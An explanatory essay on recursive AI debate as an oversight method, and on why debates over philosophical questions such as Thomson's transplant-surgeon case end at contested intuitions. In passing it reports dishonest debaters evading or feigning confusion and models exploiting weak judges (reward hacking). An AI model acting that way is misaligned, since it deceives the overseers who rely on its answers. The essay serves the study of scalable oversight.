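# Recursive AI debate when the last claim is a contested intuition

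## How recursive debate reduces a question to one claim

Debate is a procedure for training or checking AI systems in which two of them argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, either a person or a language model weaker than the debaters, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to get around a limit of training by human feedback. Developers often train a model by having people reward its better outputs, which works as long as people can tell which ones are better. Most people can't do this for a proof thousands of pages long, so they reward the model for proofs that look right.

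In the basic game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Both can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. The method depends on a conjecture by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical matter, to be settled separately for each kind of question.

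"AI safety via debate" uses the board game Go to explain how a weak judge could be useful against a strong debater. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score once two champions have played the game out. The paper also reports a small test with images, in which the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater each committed to a label and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Part of that gain comes from the judge having two labels to choose between instead of ten. When the liar did not have to commit and the judge could choose any of the ten labels, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

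Researchers now train language models with debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate made a model less likely to exploit a weaker model acting as judge, but adds that tasks involving value judgements "may behave differently". *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a fixed skill gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. Success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

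In recursive debate, each round is about one disputed part of the previous round's argument. The dispute shrinks until it reaches a leaf claim, which the judge decides without further argument. In arithmetic, where the procedure works as its inventors hoped, the leaf claim may be a single digit. In philosophy, it is often an intuition about an imagined case, and informed people may disagree about it and have no accepted way to show who is wrong.

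### Eight numbers

Eight cards lie face down, with the numbers 3, 7, 4, 6, 9, 2, 5 and 8 on them. They sum to 44. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, know the numbers, but the judge doesn't and has time to turn over only one card. Alice claims that the total is 47. The rules require her to support any total with a subtotal for each half of the cards, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to it. Bob then picks the subtotal he says is false.

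| Round | Alice's claim | Her two subtotals | The true subtotals | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight cards sum to 47 | 20 and 27 | 20 and 24 | Cards 5 to 8 |
| 2 | Cards 5 to 8 sum to 27 | 14 and 13 | 11 and 13 | Cards 5 and 6 |
| 3 | Cards 5 and 6 sum to 14 | 9 and 5 | 9 and 2 | Card 6 |

The judge turns over the sixth card, finds a 2 where Alice claimed a 5, and declares Bob the winner.

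If a total is false and two subtotals add up to it, at least one of the subtotals is false too. Alice could put the error in either half or spread it over both, but she could not remove it. Had she claimed 44 and given true subtotals, the last card would have matched her claim whichever halves Bob picked. The judge did three small additions and looked at one card. A million cards would take twenty halvings, and the judge would still look at only one card. Irving and colleagues give the same construction for counting the primes below a very large number. Alice states a count for each half of the range, Bob picks a half, and at the end the judge tests one number for primality.

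Bob's part is easy here because he can add. In harder material, an argument may contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. This is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments, and a 2025 protocol called prover-estimator debate addresses it. In the example, nobody disputes what is written on a card once it lies face up.

### The Barnes and Christiano rules

Arguments in ordinary language don't divide neatly in half. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for rules that would make the narrowing work with human debaters. The team began with free-form debates, but the dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject, and the judge lost track of which objections still stood. To fix this, the team introduced explicit recursion.

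Under the final rules, a round opens with one debater defending a claim and the other defending an objection to it. Both debaters simultaneously support their side with an argument made of two to four smaller claims. The whole argument, including the top-level claim, must fit in 250 characters. The debaters then simultaneously list objections to each other's arguments. An objection may target a particular claim or the way the claims fit together.

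A debater who faces an objection can concede it, making it part of the argument, or challenge it. If any objections are challenged, one becomes the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate. The team had no settled method for choosing among several challenged objections, so to be safe they let the dishonest debater choose. A depth limit falls by one with each round. When it reaches zero, or when no challenged objection remains, the debate goes to arbitration. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection attached, using earlier rounds only as context.

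Their own illustration is a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The dishonest debater says nine and the honest one says eight. The next round is about the primes up to 10, five against four. The last is about the primes between 5 and 10, two against one, and a judge who knows what a prime is can settle that at a glance. (The word "between" is a possible escape route, since it leaves open whether 5 itself counts. A device called cross-examination closes it by holding the debater to an earlier answer.)

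The judge is also told to assume that one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims, and that the other is not. The judge may therefore treat anything both debaters accept as true, and a debater should lose if there is clear evidence that they lied. This spares the judge from weighing two long arguments against each other, but it presupposes that a dispute which survives to the last round has an honest side and a dishonest one. That may be false when two people disagree about an imagined case, because both may be sincerely reporting how it strikes them.

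The team made the same assumption when choosing test questions. They wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript. Measuring this requires ground truth, an answer known independently of the debate. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One of the team's criteria was that for anyone who understands the problem "there is clearly one right answer". While building the dishonest case for several promising questions, they noticed that the question was underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer. They hoped to fix such questions by rewording the set-up.

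They had a different problem with a question about the odd behaviour of slinky springs. Videos showed beyond doubt what happens, but neither debaters nor experimenters could find a compelling explanation of why, and the team did not expect debate to work when a debater has evidence for an answer but cannot explain why it is true. Barnes later made a related point in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, saying that debate is poor at drawing out knowledge that does not come in explicit steps, such as a rule of thumb that has worked on every example a model has seen. An intuition is somewhat like this, since the person who has it did not consciously infer it from anything else.

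These choices were sensible for testing whether a mechanism works at all. But they meant that the experimenters developed the rules on questions where the last claim had a right answer and they knew it.

### The human oracle and the full tree

To prove results about debate, theorists model the judge as a function H, called the human oracle, that returns an answer to any leaf claim. For Irving and colleagues in 2018, H was any reasonably fast algorithm that outputs true or false. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats H as a black box that one can question but not look inside. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) lets H return a probability distribution over answers, because people do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

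If there were no need to economise, one could expand every argument and counterargument, put every leaf claim to H, and work back up to the main question. The result is the full tree, written M(H). In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) define its value from the bottom up. The value of a leaf is H's answer, and the value of any claim above it follows from the values of its sub-claims by a rule that all parties accept at the start. For the eight cards, the value of the full tree is the sum of what H reports for each card. But a full tree can be too large to work through. If every claim splits into q sub-claims at each of d levels, there are q<sup>d</sup> leaves. That gives eight leaves for the cards, but a million for ten sub-claims at each of six levels.

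Debate is a shortcut through this tree, and its guarantee has exactly that form. Under optimal play, meaning that neither debater could do better by arguing differently, debate returns the answer that the full tree would return. The shortest case shows why. Alice makes one statement x about a question q, Bob makes one reply y, and H decides. Alice can force a win just when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

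that is, when she has some statement that H upholds against every possible reply. Longer debates add further alternations of "there is" and "for all". With a number of statements that grows polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches every problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

This guarantee holds even when H is wrong, so debate can work as intended and still give a false answer. Suppose H, the judge, misreads the sixth card as a 5 when it is a 2. The full tree then gives 47 instead of the true total of 44, because it adds up what H reports. Debate also gives 47. Alice wins if she claims 47, whichever branch Bob challenges, but if she claims 44, she loses as soon as Bob steers her to the sixth card.

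The 2018 theorem avoids this by stating that for any problem in PSPACE, one can *choose* a judge such that optimal play solves it. The judge is made to fit the problem, whereas in practice the judge is whoever is available. Li and colleagues build the same condition into their definition of a tree, where the correct answer to a leaf claim is defined as the oracle's answer. "Honest" then has a technical meaning, and the winning strategy is to say what the judge will say. In one of their examples, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose 66 do, and the judge would wrongly reject one of them. The full tree still gives the right answer, since 65 is a majority. But if Alice lists all 66, she can lose the debate over that one paper, while if she anticipates the judge's mistake and leaves it out, she is safe.

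For some questions this is not a defect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of drafting a contract, where they say human judgement defines correctness. Irving and colleagues' question of where to go on holiday is similar, because if the judge prefers Bali on reflection, there is no further fact the judge could have missed. The sixth card is different because it is a 2 whatever anyone reports. Philosophers dispute whether a verdict about an imagined case is like the holiday question or like the card, but the mathematics is the same either way.

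Irving lists "M(H) is safe" as an assumption that has to hold before any debate begins, and remarks that it is a lot to ask. If H is systematically wrong about some kind of question, M has to be built so that it gets its answer from other questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. One of its main assumptions is "good human input", meaning that the judgements reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that reach the judge. The sketch covers only technical questions about AI research and leaves out any that involve value judgements, partly because Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect less systematic bias in the questions that remain.

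### How little the judge has to inspect

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, across the question and the transcript, to decide a debate correctly. The paper proves that for essentially everything debate can decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million bits, the judge would need to inspect around twenty.

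In the proof, Alice writes out the whole computation, one line for each elementary step, and Bob points to a single line that he says does not follow. The judge checks that line against the two values it depends on. If the computation has s steps, Bob's pointer takes log<sub>2</sub> s bits, and the check takes three more, one for the value Alice wrote and two for its inputs. For a million steps, that makes about 23 bits, 20 of which locate the line. The judge cannot do much better. A judge who asks ℓ yes-or-no questions, each depending on the answers so far, can reach at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup> different places, so any problem in which each of n input bits can matter needs at least log<sub>2</sub> n questions.

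This leaves the judge very little to read, but only three of those 23 bits bear on whether anything is true, and the outcome for the whole computation depends on one small check. That is harmless when the check is a matter of logic, such as whether a 1 and a 0 yield a 0 under "and". In the model, the judge never makes a mistake, and what happens when answering the queries depends on a person's values is one of the paper's open problems. The number of bits is also a poor measure of how hard it is to judge an imagined case, which may take a minute to read and remain unsettled after decades of argument.

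Wrong verdicts do further damage when debate is used for training, because the debaters learn from the verdicts what counts as correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know the judge's standard in advance, receive one verdict per debate, and never see the true answers. For any constant d above 1, the paper constructs problems on which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but every learner makes at least on the order of d times k mistakes if the judge errs in k debates. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, a learner can limit its mistakes under k corrupted labels to about k, plus a term that matters less as k grows. On the constructed problems, a judge who is wrong in one debate out of a hundred can leave the trained system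 wrong several times as often, and more debates under the same judge need not bring the rate down. These are worst cases, and many real problems may be easier.

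## How a philosophical argument comes to rest on an intuition

In the card example, the dispute ended at a number that anyone could read. Suppose instead that the dispute is over the truth of act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is morally right if and only if it maximises well-being. No observation settles this directly, so philosophers usually test such a theory by describing a situation, often a very unlikely one, and asking whether the theory gives the right answer.

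In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) imagines a transplant surgeon whose operations always succeed. Five patients will die today unless they get organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he declines. Thomson reports that everybody she asked said the surgeon may not cut him up to save the five.

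### The method of cases

Philosophers call this way of testing a theory the method of cases. It has four parts:

1. A description of a case, here the surgeon's predicament.
2. A verdict on the case, that operating would be wrong.
3. What the theory implies about the case, that operating would be right, because five people live and only one dies.
4. The conclusion that the theory is false, because what it implies contradicts the verdict.

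The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives examples of intuitions from many branches of philosophy. Ned Block, for instance, imagined the citizens of China organised so that together they do what the parts of a brain do. Most people judge that the nation would have no experiences of its own. That judgment counts against functionalism, the theory that anything with the right functional organisation has a mind.

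The cases are strange because any credible moral theory gives plausible answers about ordinary life, so one has to look at extraordinary situations to tell the theories apart, as Kauppinen points out in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*. He adds that people must be able to reach the verdict without inferring it from a theory. If they could know that the surgeon acts wrongly only by deriving it from a moral principle, the case could not test moral principles. The verdict can still take time to reach. Kauppinen compares it to judging a work of art, which can take long study without being a matter of drawing a conclusion from premises. He also thinks that even a competent verdict can be mistaken, so it is a good reason to reject a theory but not proof that the theory is false.

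### The surgeon tree

Suppose Alice claims that act utilitarianism is false and Bob defends the theory. As in Barnes and Christiano's rules, Alice supports each claim with a few smaller ones, and Bob picks one to challenge.

| Node | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Act utilitarianism is false | Main claim, resting on 1, 2 and 3 |
| 1 | Act utilitarianism implies that it is right for the surgeon to operate | Rests on 1a to 1d |
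| 1a | According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if it maximises well-being | Logical (a definition) |
| 1b | Operating kills one person and saves five with equally good lives ahead of them, and nothing else would save the five | Factual |
| 1c | The operation has no bad side effects | Factual |
| 1d | Given 1a, 1b and 1c, the theory implies that operating is right | Logical |
| 2 | It is wrong for the surgeon to operate | Intuition |
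| 3 | A theory is false if it implies that a wrong act is right | Logical |

Bob might start with 1b and say that one of the five will die first, so the surgeon could then use that patient's healthy organs for some of the others. Alice replies that in her case the organs of the five are useless to one another. Bob turns to 1c and says that word would get out and people would stop going for check-ups. Crooked Timber's *Counterintuitive intuitions* lists what Alice needs to add here: the five emerge healthy, the source of the organs stays secret, nobody catches or punishes the doctor, and the doctor knows all this to a high degree of probability, even though many other people help with the operation. Alice can add these facts because the case is imaginary. They make it less like real hospital cases, but they leave Bob with no facts to dispute.

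He can't dispute the logical claims for long either. He could object to claim 3 by saying that his theory is only meant for situations that actually arise, but not if he accepted at the start that it covers every possible act. He then has to say that the surgeon acts rightly, Alice says that the surgeon acts wrongly, and claim 2 goes to the judge, who has nothing to look at that would settle it.

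Exactly what claim 2 is about can be unclear, because no description of a case is complete. Thomson's surgeon story runs to more than 900 characters, over three times what the Barnes and Christiano rules allow for a whole argument, and still leaves almost every detail open. For example, the young man may have poisoned the five patients himself. Thomson mentions a similar possibility for another of her cases, where the five workmen on a railway track might be Mafia members who have tied an innocent man to the other track.

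This causes trouble for the most natural way of writing the argument down. Let S(a) mean that a is the act of operating in a situation that fits the story, M(a) that a maximises well-being, and R(a) that a is right. The symbol □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly". Act utilitarianism is then the claim

□∀a (R(a) ↔ M(a)).

Alice might try to refute it by saying that in every possible situation that fits the story, operating maximises well-being and is wrong:

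□∀a (S(a) → (M(a) ∧ ¬R(a))).

But this is too strong, because Bob needs only one odd way of filling in the story to show that it is false. Timothy Williamson raised this problem about Gettier's cases, which come up below. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* reviews half a dozen repairs. The simplest, from Anna-Sara Malmgren, asks for much less. Applied to the surgeon, it becomes

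◇∃a (S(a) ∧ M(a) ∧ ¬R(a)).

To contradict the theory, Alice needs only one possible version of the story in which operating maximises well-being and is still wrong. Bob can't answer her by describing another version in which the young man is a poisoner. But a judge who pictures Bob's version will be judging a different case from Alice's, so the debaters have to agree on the details before the judge decides.

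### What an intuition is

Philosophers call the judge's response to claim 2 an intuition, but they disagree about what an intuition is. David Lewis wrote that "our 'intuitions' are simply opinions," as are our philosophical theories, a view that avoids positing a special mental state. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can have an intuition without believing it. Someone who has worked out which of the claims in a paradox is false may still find that it seems true. Something similar happens with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines still looks longer after you have measured both.

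For Williamson, an intuition may be no more than an inclination to believe something. This allows for a person who is inclined to believe a claim but resists. It is also very broad, since it covers even your disposition to believe that there is a dog behind you if you looked. Ernest Sosa therefore limits intuitions to cases where merely understanding a claim disposes you to believe it. George Bealer objects that people have many such dispositions without having any intuitions. Someone driving home in heavy traffic may be disposed to accept an axiom of set theory on understanding it, but have no intuition about set theory at that moment.

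Bealer takes an intuition to be a conscious episode of its own kind, in which something seems true. For example, when people first meet one of De Morgan's laws, such as that "not both A and B" amounts to "not A or not B", it often seems neither true nor false to them. After a moment's thought, it just seems true. Elijah Chudnoff similarly holds that an intuition presents something as true, much as perception does. Williamson says that when he considers Gettier's cases, he finds no such state in himself, only an inclination to believe.

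These differences matter when the judge is a convinced utilitarian. She may believe that the surgeon should operate even though the killing strikes her as wrong. On Lewis's account, her intuition is that operating is right, because that is her opinion, whereas on Bealer's it is that operating is wrong, because that is how it seems to her. She could therefore give opposite answers to "Is it wrong?" and "Does it seem wrong to you?", so a human oracle that answers the first question would be a different function from one that answers the second.

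For most purposes, an intuition can be defined broadly as a judgement, or an impression that something is so, that a person has not consciously inferred from other beliefs. This covers what Bealer and Williamson describe, and everything Lewis counts as an intuition except opinions reached by reasoning. It also covers perceptual judgements, such as seeing that it is raining, but a judgement about whether an imaginary surgeon acts wrongly is not perceptual.

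### Gettier's cases

The method of cases has sometimes ended in near agreement. The best-known example is *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963), a three-page paper about the view that a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. So his belief is true and justified, but Gettier takes it to be clear that it is not knowledge.

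The tree for this argument looks much like the one for the surgeon case. The facts about the coins are stipulations, the contradiction with the definition is a matter of logic, and the claim that Smith does not know is the intuition. Gettier also states two assumptions at the outset. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if you are justified in believing one thing and correctly deduce another from it, you are justified in believing that too. A debater could challenge the second assumption, and the debate might then end at a different intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a general principle similar to this assumption among those that people have called intuitive.

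Most philosophers accepted Gettier's verdict and gave up the definition. Williamson treats the argument as the model for the whole method, on the grounds that if any thought experiments in philosophy succeed, Gettier's do. The surgeon case has not had the same effect on act utilitarianism, even though Thomson found nobody who would let the surgeon operate. (How widely people share either verdict is a question for surveys.)

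Part of the explanation is probably the support each theory already had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the definition of knowledge had little or no intuitive appeal, and philosophers had good reason to accept it only because it fitted their earlier judgements about knowledge. A clear case that it didn't fit took that support away. Act utilitarianism has more intuitive appeal. It is hard to deny that five deaths are worse than one, and a utilitarian may be surer of this than of any verdict about surgeons.

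Such a utilitarian can grant that the operation seems wrong. Functionalists usually grant that Block's nation seems to lack experiences, and then try to explain the impression away or adjust their theory to fit it. So a case can strike nearly everyone the same way, and people can still dispute the verdict because they disagree about whether things are as they seem.

### The objection that philosophers argue for their verdicts

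Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch deny that philosophers rest their arguments on intuitions at all. Cappelen, in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, complains that nobody had ever made a detailed case that they do. If someone claimed that philosophers tend to eat carrots while writing about thought experiments, he says, we would want evidence about their eating habits. He therefore collected the features that theorists ascribe to intuitions, searched famous papers for judgements that have them, and reports finding none. One of these features, which he calls "Rock", is that a judgement justifies other claims but needs no justification itself. A leaf claim has much the same role in a debate.

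Deutsch's argument in his book *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015) starts from an ambiguity, which Chudnoff sets out in *The Reality of the Intuitive*. "The intuition that Smith does not know" can refer to someone's mental state or to the claim that Smith does not know. Gettier uses the claim as a premise. He nowhere argues that Smith lacks knowledge because people find it intuitive that he does. Deutsch says the claim is supported by further argument. Gettier's text gives this view some support, because right after saying that Smith does not know, Gettier gives a reason. Smith's belief is true because of the number of coins in his own pocket, but he based it on a count of the coins in Jones's.

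Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, extends the objection to moral philosophy and uses Thomson's paper as a main example. Herok looks for published arguments of the form "it seems that p, therefore p" and holds that ethicists don't make them. His thesis covers only the support that philosophers offer in print. He allows that some ethicists may privately believe things just because they find them intuitive, so the thesis could be true even if every judge in every debate decided claim 2 by intuition.

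Malmgren (2013), in *Philosophy Without Intuitions*, a review of Cappelen's book, replies that Cappelen shows at most that the leading theories of intuition are wrong about the judgements they describe. One can identify those judgements by example, such as the one a student makes on first reading Gettier, without assuming that they feel special or need no support. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the judgements need an argument, which is what matters for debate. If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, Alice should argue for claim 2 rather than send it to the judge yet, and the tree would continue below the supposed leaf.

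### Extending the surgeon tree

Thomson's paper is a good test because she spends much of it looking for the reason the surgeon may not operate. Suppose Alice draws on it to defend claim 2.

Alice might begin with Philippa Foot's suggestion that killing one person is worse than letting five die. Bob answers with a case in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thinks the bystander is permitted to turn it. If so, killing one is not always worse than letting five die, and Alice has to give up her reason or reject Thomson's verdict.

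Alice then says that the surgeon would be using the young man merely as a means. Thomson considers a more precise version of this idea, on which you use someone to save the five only if you could not have saved them had that person vanished just beforehand. The surgeon meets this condition but the bystander does not. In another version of the trolley case, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of the large man standing on it keeps the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the man to be there, and so uses him by this test. Thomson still thinks that the bystander may turn the trolley, since a bit of extra track can hardly make a major moral difference, though she notes that some people feel more uncomfortable about this version.

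Rights might explain the difference between the two cases, but Thomson sees no easy way to establish that the surgeon infringes a right and the bystander does not. The young man has a right not to be killed, and rights "trump" utilities, a phrase Thomson borrows from Ronald Dworkin. But the man on the side track seems to have the same right. Alice would be arguing in a circle if she said that he lacks this right because killing him is permissible, and that killing him is permissible because he lacks this right.

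Thomson proposes that the bystander may act because he makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, by means that do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. The surgeon does not divert a threat, and has to infringe the young man's rights to save the five. Herok thinks a principle of this kind justifies Thomson's verdicts, but Thomson's wording suggests that the verdicts support the principle. She does not find it clear why diverting threats should be exempt. She defends the exemption by saying that it seems to allow what "intuition tells us" is clearly permissible and to rule out what is clearly not.

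Herok replies to the suggestion that philosophers infer principles from verdicts because the principles explain the verdicts best. He says that someone reasoning this way would normally compare rival explanations, and he finds no such comparison in his example from Plato. Thomson, however, spends much of her paper comparing rival explanations. Herok also cites a case in which the bystander can only throw the switch by using a nail file that belongs to the man on the side track, without his permission. Thomson did not find it obvious that this is allowed, but others told her it clearly is. As Herok reads her, she agrees with them because the property rights involved are trivial. But in her paper, she first says that she guesses the others are right, and then infers that this must be because the rights are trivial.

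Even if Alice can defend Thomson's proposal, Bob can still ask why rights should outweigh well-being at all. Thomson writes that "something like this must be correct" and goes on from there. That is reasonable in her paper, which is not addressed to utilitarians. In this debate it puts Alice almost back where she began, because if an act that maximises well-being can be wrong because it infringes a right, act utilitarianism is false. After several rounds of argument, she has moved from a claim about one surgeon to a general claim that Bob is at least as likely to reject. The verdicts on the cases discussed along the way are not secure either. Kauppinen describes a general consensus among philosophers that it is permissible to turn the trolley, and names Thomson's later work, from 2008, as the most notable exception.

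Chudnoff argues that philosophical arguments have to rest on intuition in something like this way. If an argument justifies a verdict, one can ask what justifies its premises, and keep asking the same of each answer. The chain of answers can end in beliefs justified by intuition, in beliefs justified without inference by something else, such as perception, or in unjustified beliefs. It can also go in a circle or continue forever. Chudnoff rejects the last three options, though he admits that he has said nothing conclusive about circles and endless chains. He also doubts that perception could take the place of intuition, because philosophical claims are typically about what is necessary, general or good, and perception does not seem able to justify those claims.

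The depth limit in a recursive debate rules out an endless chain of supporting claims, but it can also end the debate at a claim that the debaters could have supported further with more rounds. Circular support is a more serious difficulty. Some philosophers think that moral beliefs are justified by how well they all fit together, and a tree in which every claim rests only on the claims below it cannot represent that.

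Chudnoff's argument implies that philosophers must rely on intuitions somewhere, but it allows, as Deutsch holds, that the verdict about the case need not be one of them. Deutsch replies that this is enough for his purposes, because he wants to defend philosophy against experiments that cast doubt on case verdicts, and those experiments did not test intuitions deeper in the argument. In a debate, replacing the leaf with a deeper claim helps only if the deeper claim is less contested. That may be true in some disputes, but it was not true in the surgeon case.

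Cappelen argues that people can know a verdict without resting it on an intuition, because we know a great deal that we can't readily state. One of his examples is Saul Kripke's remark that a man in the street who knows only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" can still use the name to refer to him. Cappelen says ordinary speakers can tell that this is true because they have used names all their lives. If asked why it is true, they can offer scraps of argument, such as a comparison with other names. On this view, claim 2 may have plenty of support that Alice could never write down. A debater can extend the tree only as far as someone can put the reasons into words, so the judge has to decide without the remaining reasons.

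## What a judge can check about an intuition

The surgeon tree leaves the judge with claim 2, that it is wrong for the surgeon to operate. Telling her to "decide" this claim is ambiguous, because a protocol could put at least six questions to her about it:

1. Is the case coherent and fully described?
2. Does act utilitarianism really imply that operating is right?
3. Does this judge have the intuition that operating is wrong?
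4. Do most informed people have it?
5. Does it survive a change in the wording of the case, or in the order in which people read it alongside others?
6. Is operating wrong?

Alice can refute act utilitarianism only if the answer to question 6 is yes. Reasoning, reports and experiments can settle the first five questions, at least roughly, but a utilitarian could answer yes to all of them and still say that the surgeon should operate.

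### What reasoning, reports and experiments can settle

The judge tests a case for coherence by looking for stipulations that contradict each other. Alice has said that the operation stays secret and that many people help with it, which is hard to imagine but not contradictory. The judge can ask for a description that settles every detail that either debater says would change the verdict, but not for a complete one. A coherent story describes a definite case that people can have a view about. If no possible situation fitted the story, Alice's argument would fail, because no possible act of operating would both maximise well-being and be wrong.

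Once the debaters have specified the details, as Alice did in defending claim 1, logic is enough to determine whether the theory implies the disputed result. But Bob can't decide by logic alone whether to give up the theory or accept the result.

Even here the judge has to accept some inference without further argument. *Evidence Neutrality* (Weatherson 2009) retells Lewis Carroll's fable in which Achilles knows p, knows that if p then q, and tries to infer q. A tortoise asks whether that is a good inference. Achilles says it is, and the tortoise suggests adding this as another premise. The tortoise then raises the same doubt about the inference from the longer list of premises, and so on without end. Bob could do this to Alice until the rounds ran out. The usual lesson is that rules of inference differ from premises, and at some point one has to use a rule instead of defending it. This doesn't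 help Alice with claim 2, because there Bob disputes a premise.

The judge is the obvious person to ask whether she has the intuition, but her report may be mistaken. On some definitions, an intuition must have a certain kind of cause, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people cannot directly observe the unconscious causes of their beliefs. She could also be wrong about what her intuition is. *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (Huemer 2007) mentions a common account on which philosophers before Saul Kripke thought they had an intuition that water might not have been H<sub>2</sub>O, when their intuition was really that something with the surface properties of water might not have been H<sub>2</sub>O. Similarly, a judge may report that operating is wrong when her intuition is really that anyone willing to do it would be a dangerous doctor, which a utilitarian can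 accept.

People's interests can also distort their reports. Williamson (2004) says in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* that philosophers have "a powerful vested interest" in persuading themselves that the intuitions on their side are stronger than they are. A judge who doesn't care who wins has less of this interest than the debaters, which is a reason to ask her instead of them.

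A survey can show whether most informed people share the intuition, once someone has decided who counts as informed. The term could cover nearly everyone who has understood the story, or only people who know the arguments, most of whom will be philosophers, many with a theory to protect. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, cites a study of a Gettier case set in a hospital, in which roughly 70% to 90% of people across 23 countries agreed with Gettier. He also describes a survey showing that who answers can matter even when the correct answer is visible. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed almost 700 American adults photographs of Donald Trump's half-empty inauguration and Barack Obama's crowded one, and asked which had more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the half-empty one, compared with 3% of people who had not voted. If most informed people do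 share an intuition, those who reject it should be able to explain why so many people are mistaken.

Experimenters can test whether wording and order affect people's verdicts by giving different versions of a case to different groups. Some verdicts change a lot between versions, and others hardly change. A stable verdict is probably a response to the case and not to its presentation, but it can still be false.

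In set theory, for example, the naive comprehension principle says, roughly, that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Huemer says that this still seems correct, though we know it is not. People who don't know about the paradoxes tend to find it obvious, and no rewording makes it look false. Mathematicians discovered the error by deriving a contradiction from the principle. If a debate stopped at this principle, the honest debater could ask for another round and show the judge the contradiction. Neither side of the surgeon dispute can do this, because "operating is wrong" and "operating is right" are each consistent with the story.

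### From "it seems so" to "it is so"

Suppose the judge sincerely reports that operating seems wrong to her, and Alice wants her to conclude that it is wrong. The inference is not valid, but many good inferences aren't. In Weatherson's football example, Celtic are champions if they won today, and a trusted friend tells you that they won, so you conclude that they are champions. Your friend could be mistaken, but you have reasoned well, presumably because your friend is usually right about such things. The judge seems to need similar assurance that her own intuitions are usually right.

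Huemer thinks that she doesn't. According to his principle of phenomenal conservatism, if something seems true to you and you have no reason to doubt it, you thereby have at least some justification for believing it. The principle covers perception, memory, introspection and intuition alike. His main argument is that anyone who rejects it undermines their own position:

1. With a few exceptions, such as self-deception, people base their beliefs on how things seem to them.
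2. If someone bases a belief on something that gives no justification for it, the belief is unjustified.
3. So if the way things seem gives no justification, hardly any beliefs are justified.
4. This includes the belief that phenomenal conservatism is false, because its critics also hold that belief on the basis of how things seem to them.

Huemer illustrates the second step with a man called Henry, who understands compelling arguments for evolution but refuses to accept them. Then a tarot reader tells him that evolution is true, and he believes her. Henry had good reasons to believe it, but his belief is unjustified because he bases it on the tarot reader's word.

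Laurence BonJour objects that nobody has shown that beliefs based on how things seem are likely to be true. Huemer replies that he can easily show this if he may use his own principle. It seems to him that there is a table in front of him and that 2 + 2 = 4, and both are true. Examples like these make it seem to him that most of what seems true to him is true. He considers it unfair to demand that he show this without the principle, since even the correct theory of justification might be impossible to support without relying on that theory.

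This may be a good answer for one person deciding what to believe, but a debate needs a winner. Phenomenal conservatism applies to a utilitarian judge as much as to anyone else, so if it seems to her that the surgeon should save the five, she has some justification for believing that. Michael Tooley's notes on Huemer's book, *Michael Huemer, Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, make this point with a list of things that might seem true to somebody, ending with David Lewis's concrete possible worlds. Huemer can accept this, because justified beliefs can be false. But it means that two judges could give opposite verdicts on claim 2 and both be justified.

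The condition of having no reason for doubt may not be met when informed people disagree about the claim, or when the intuition may come from a bad source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* lists such "tainted sources" among the standard objections to the principle. If a judge's theory has shaped how a case strikes her, her reaction is not independent support for that theory.

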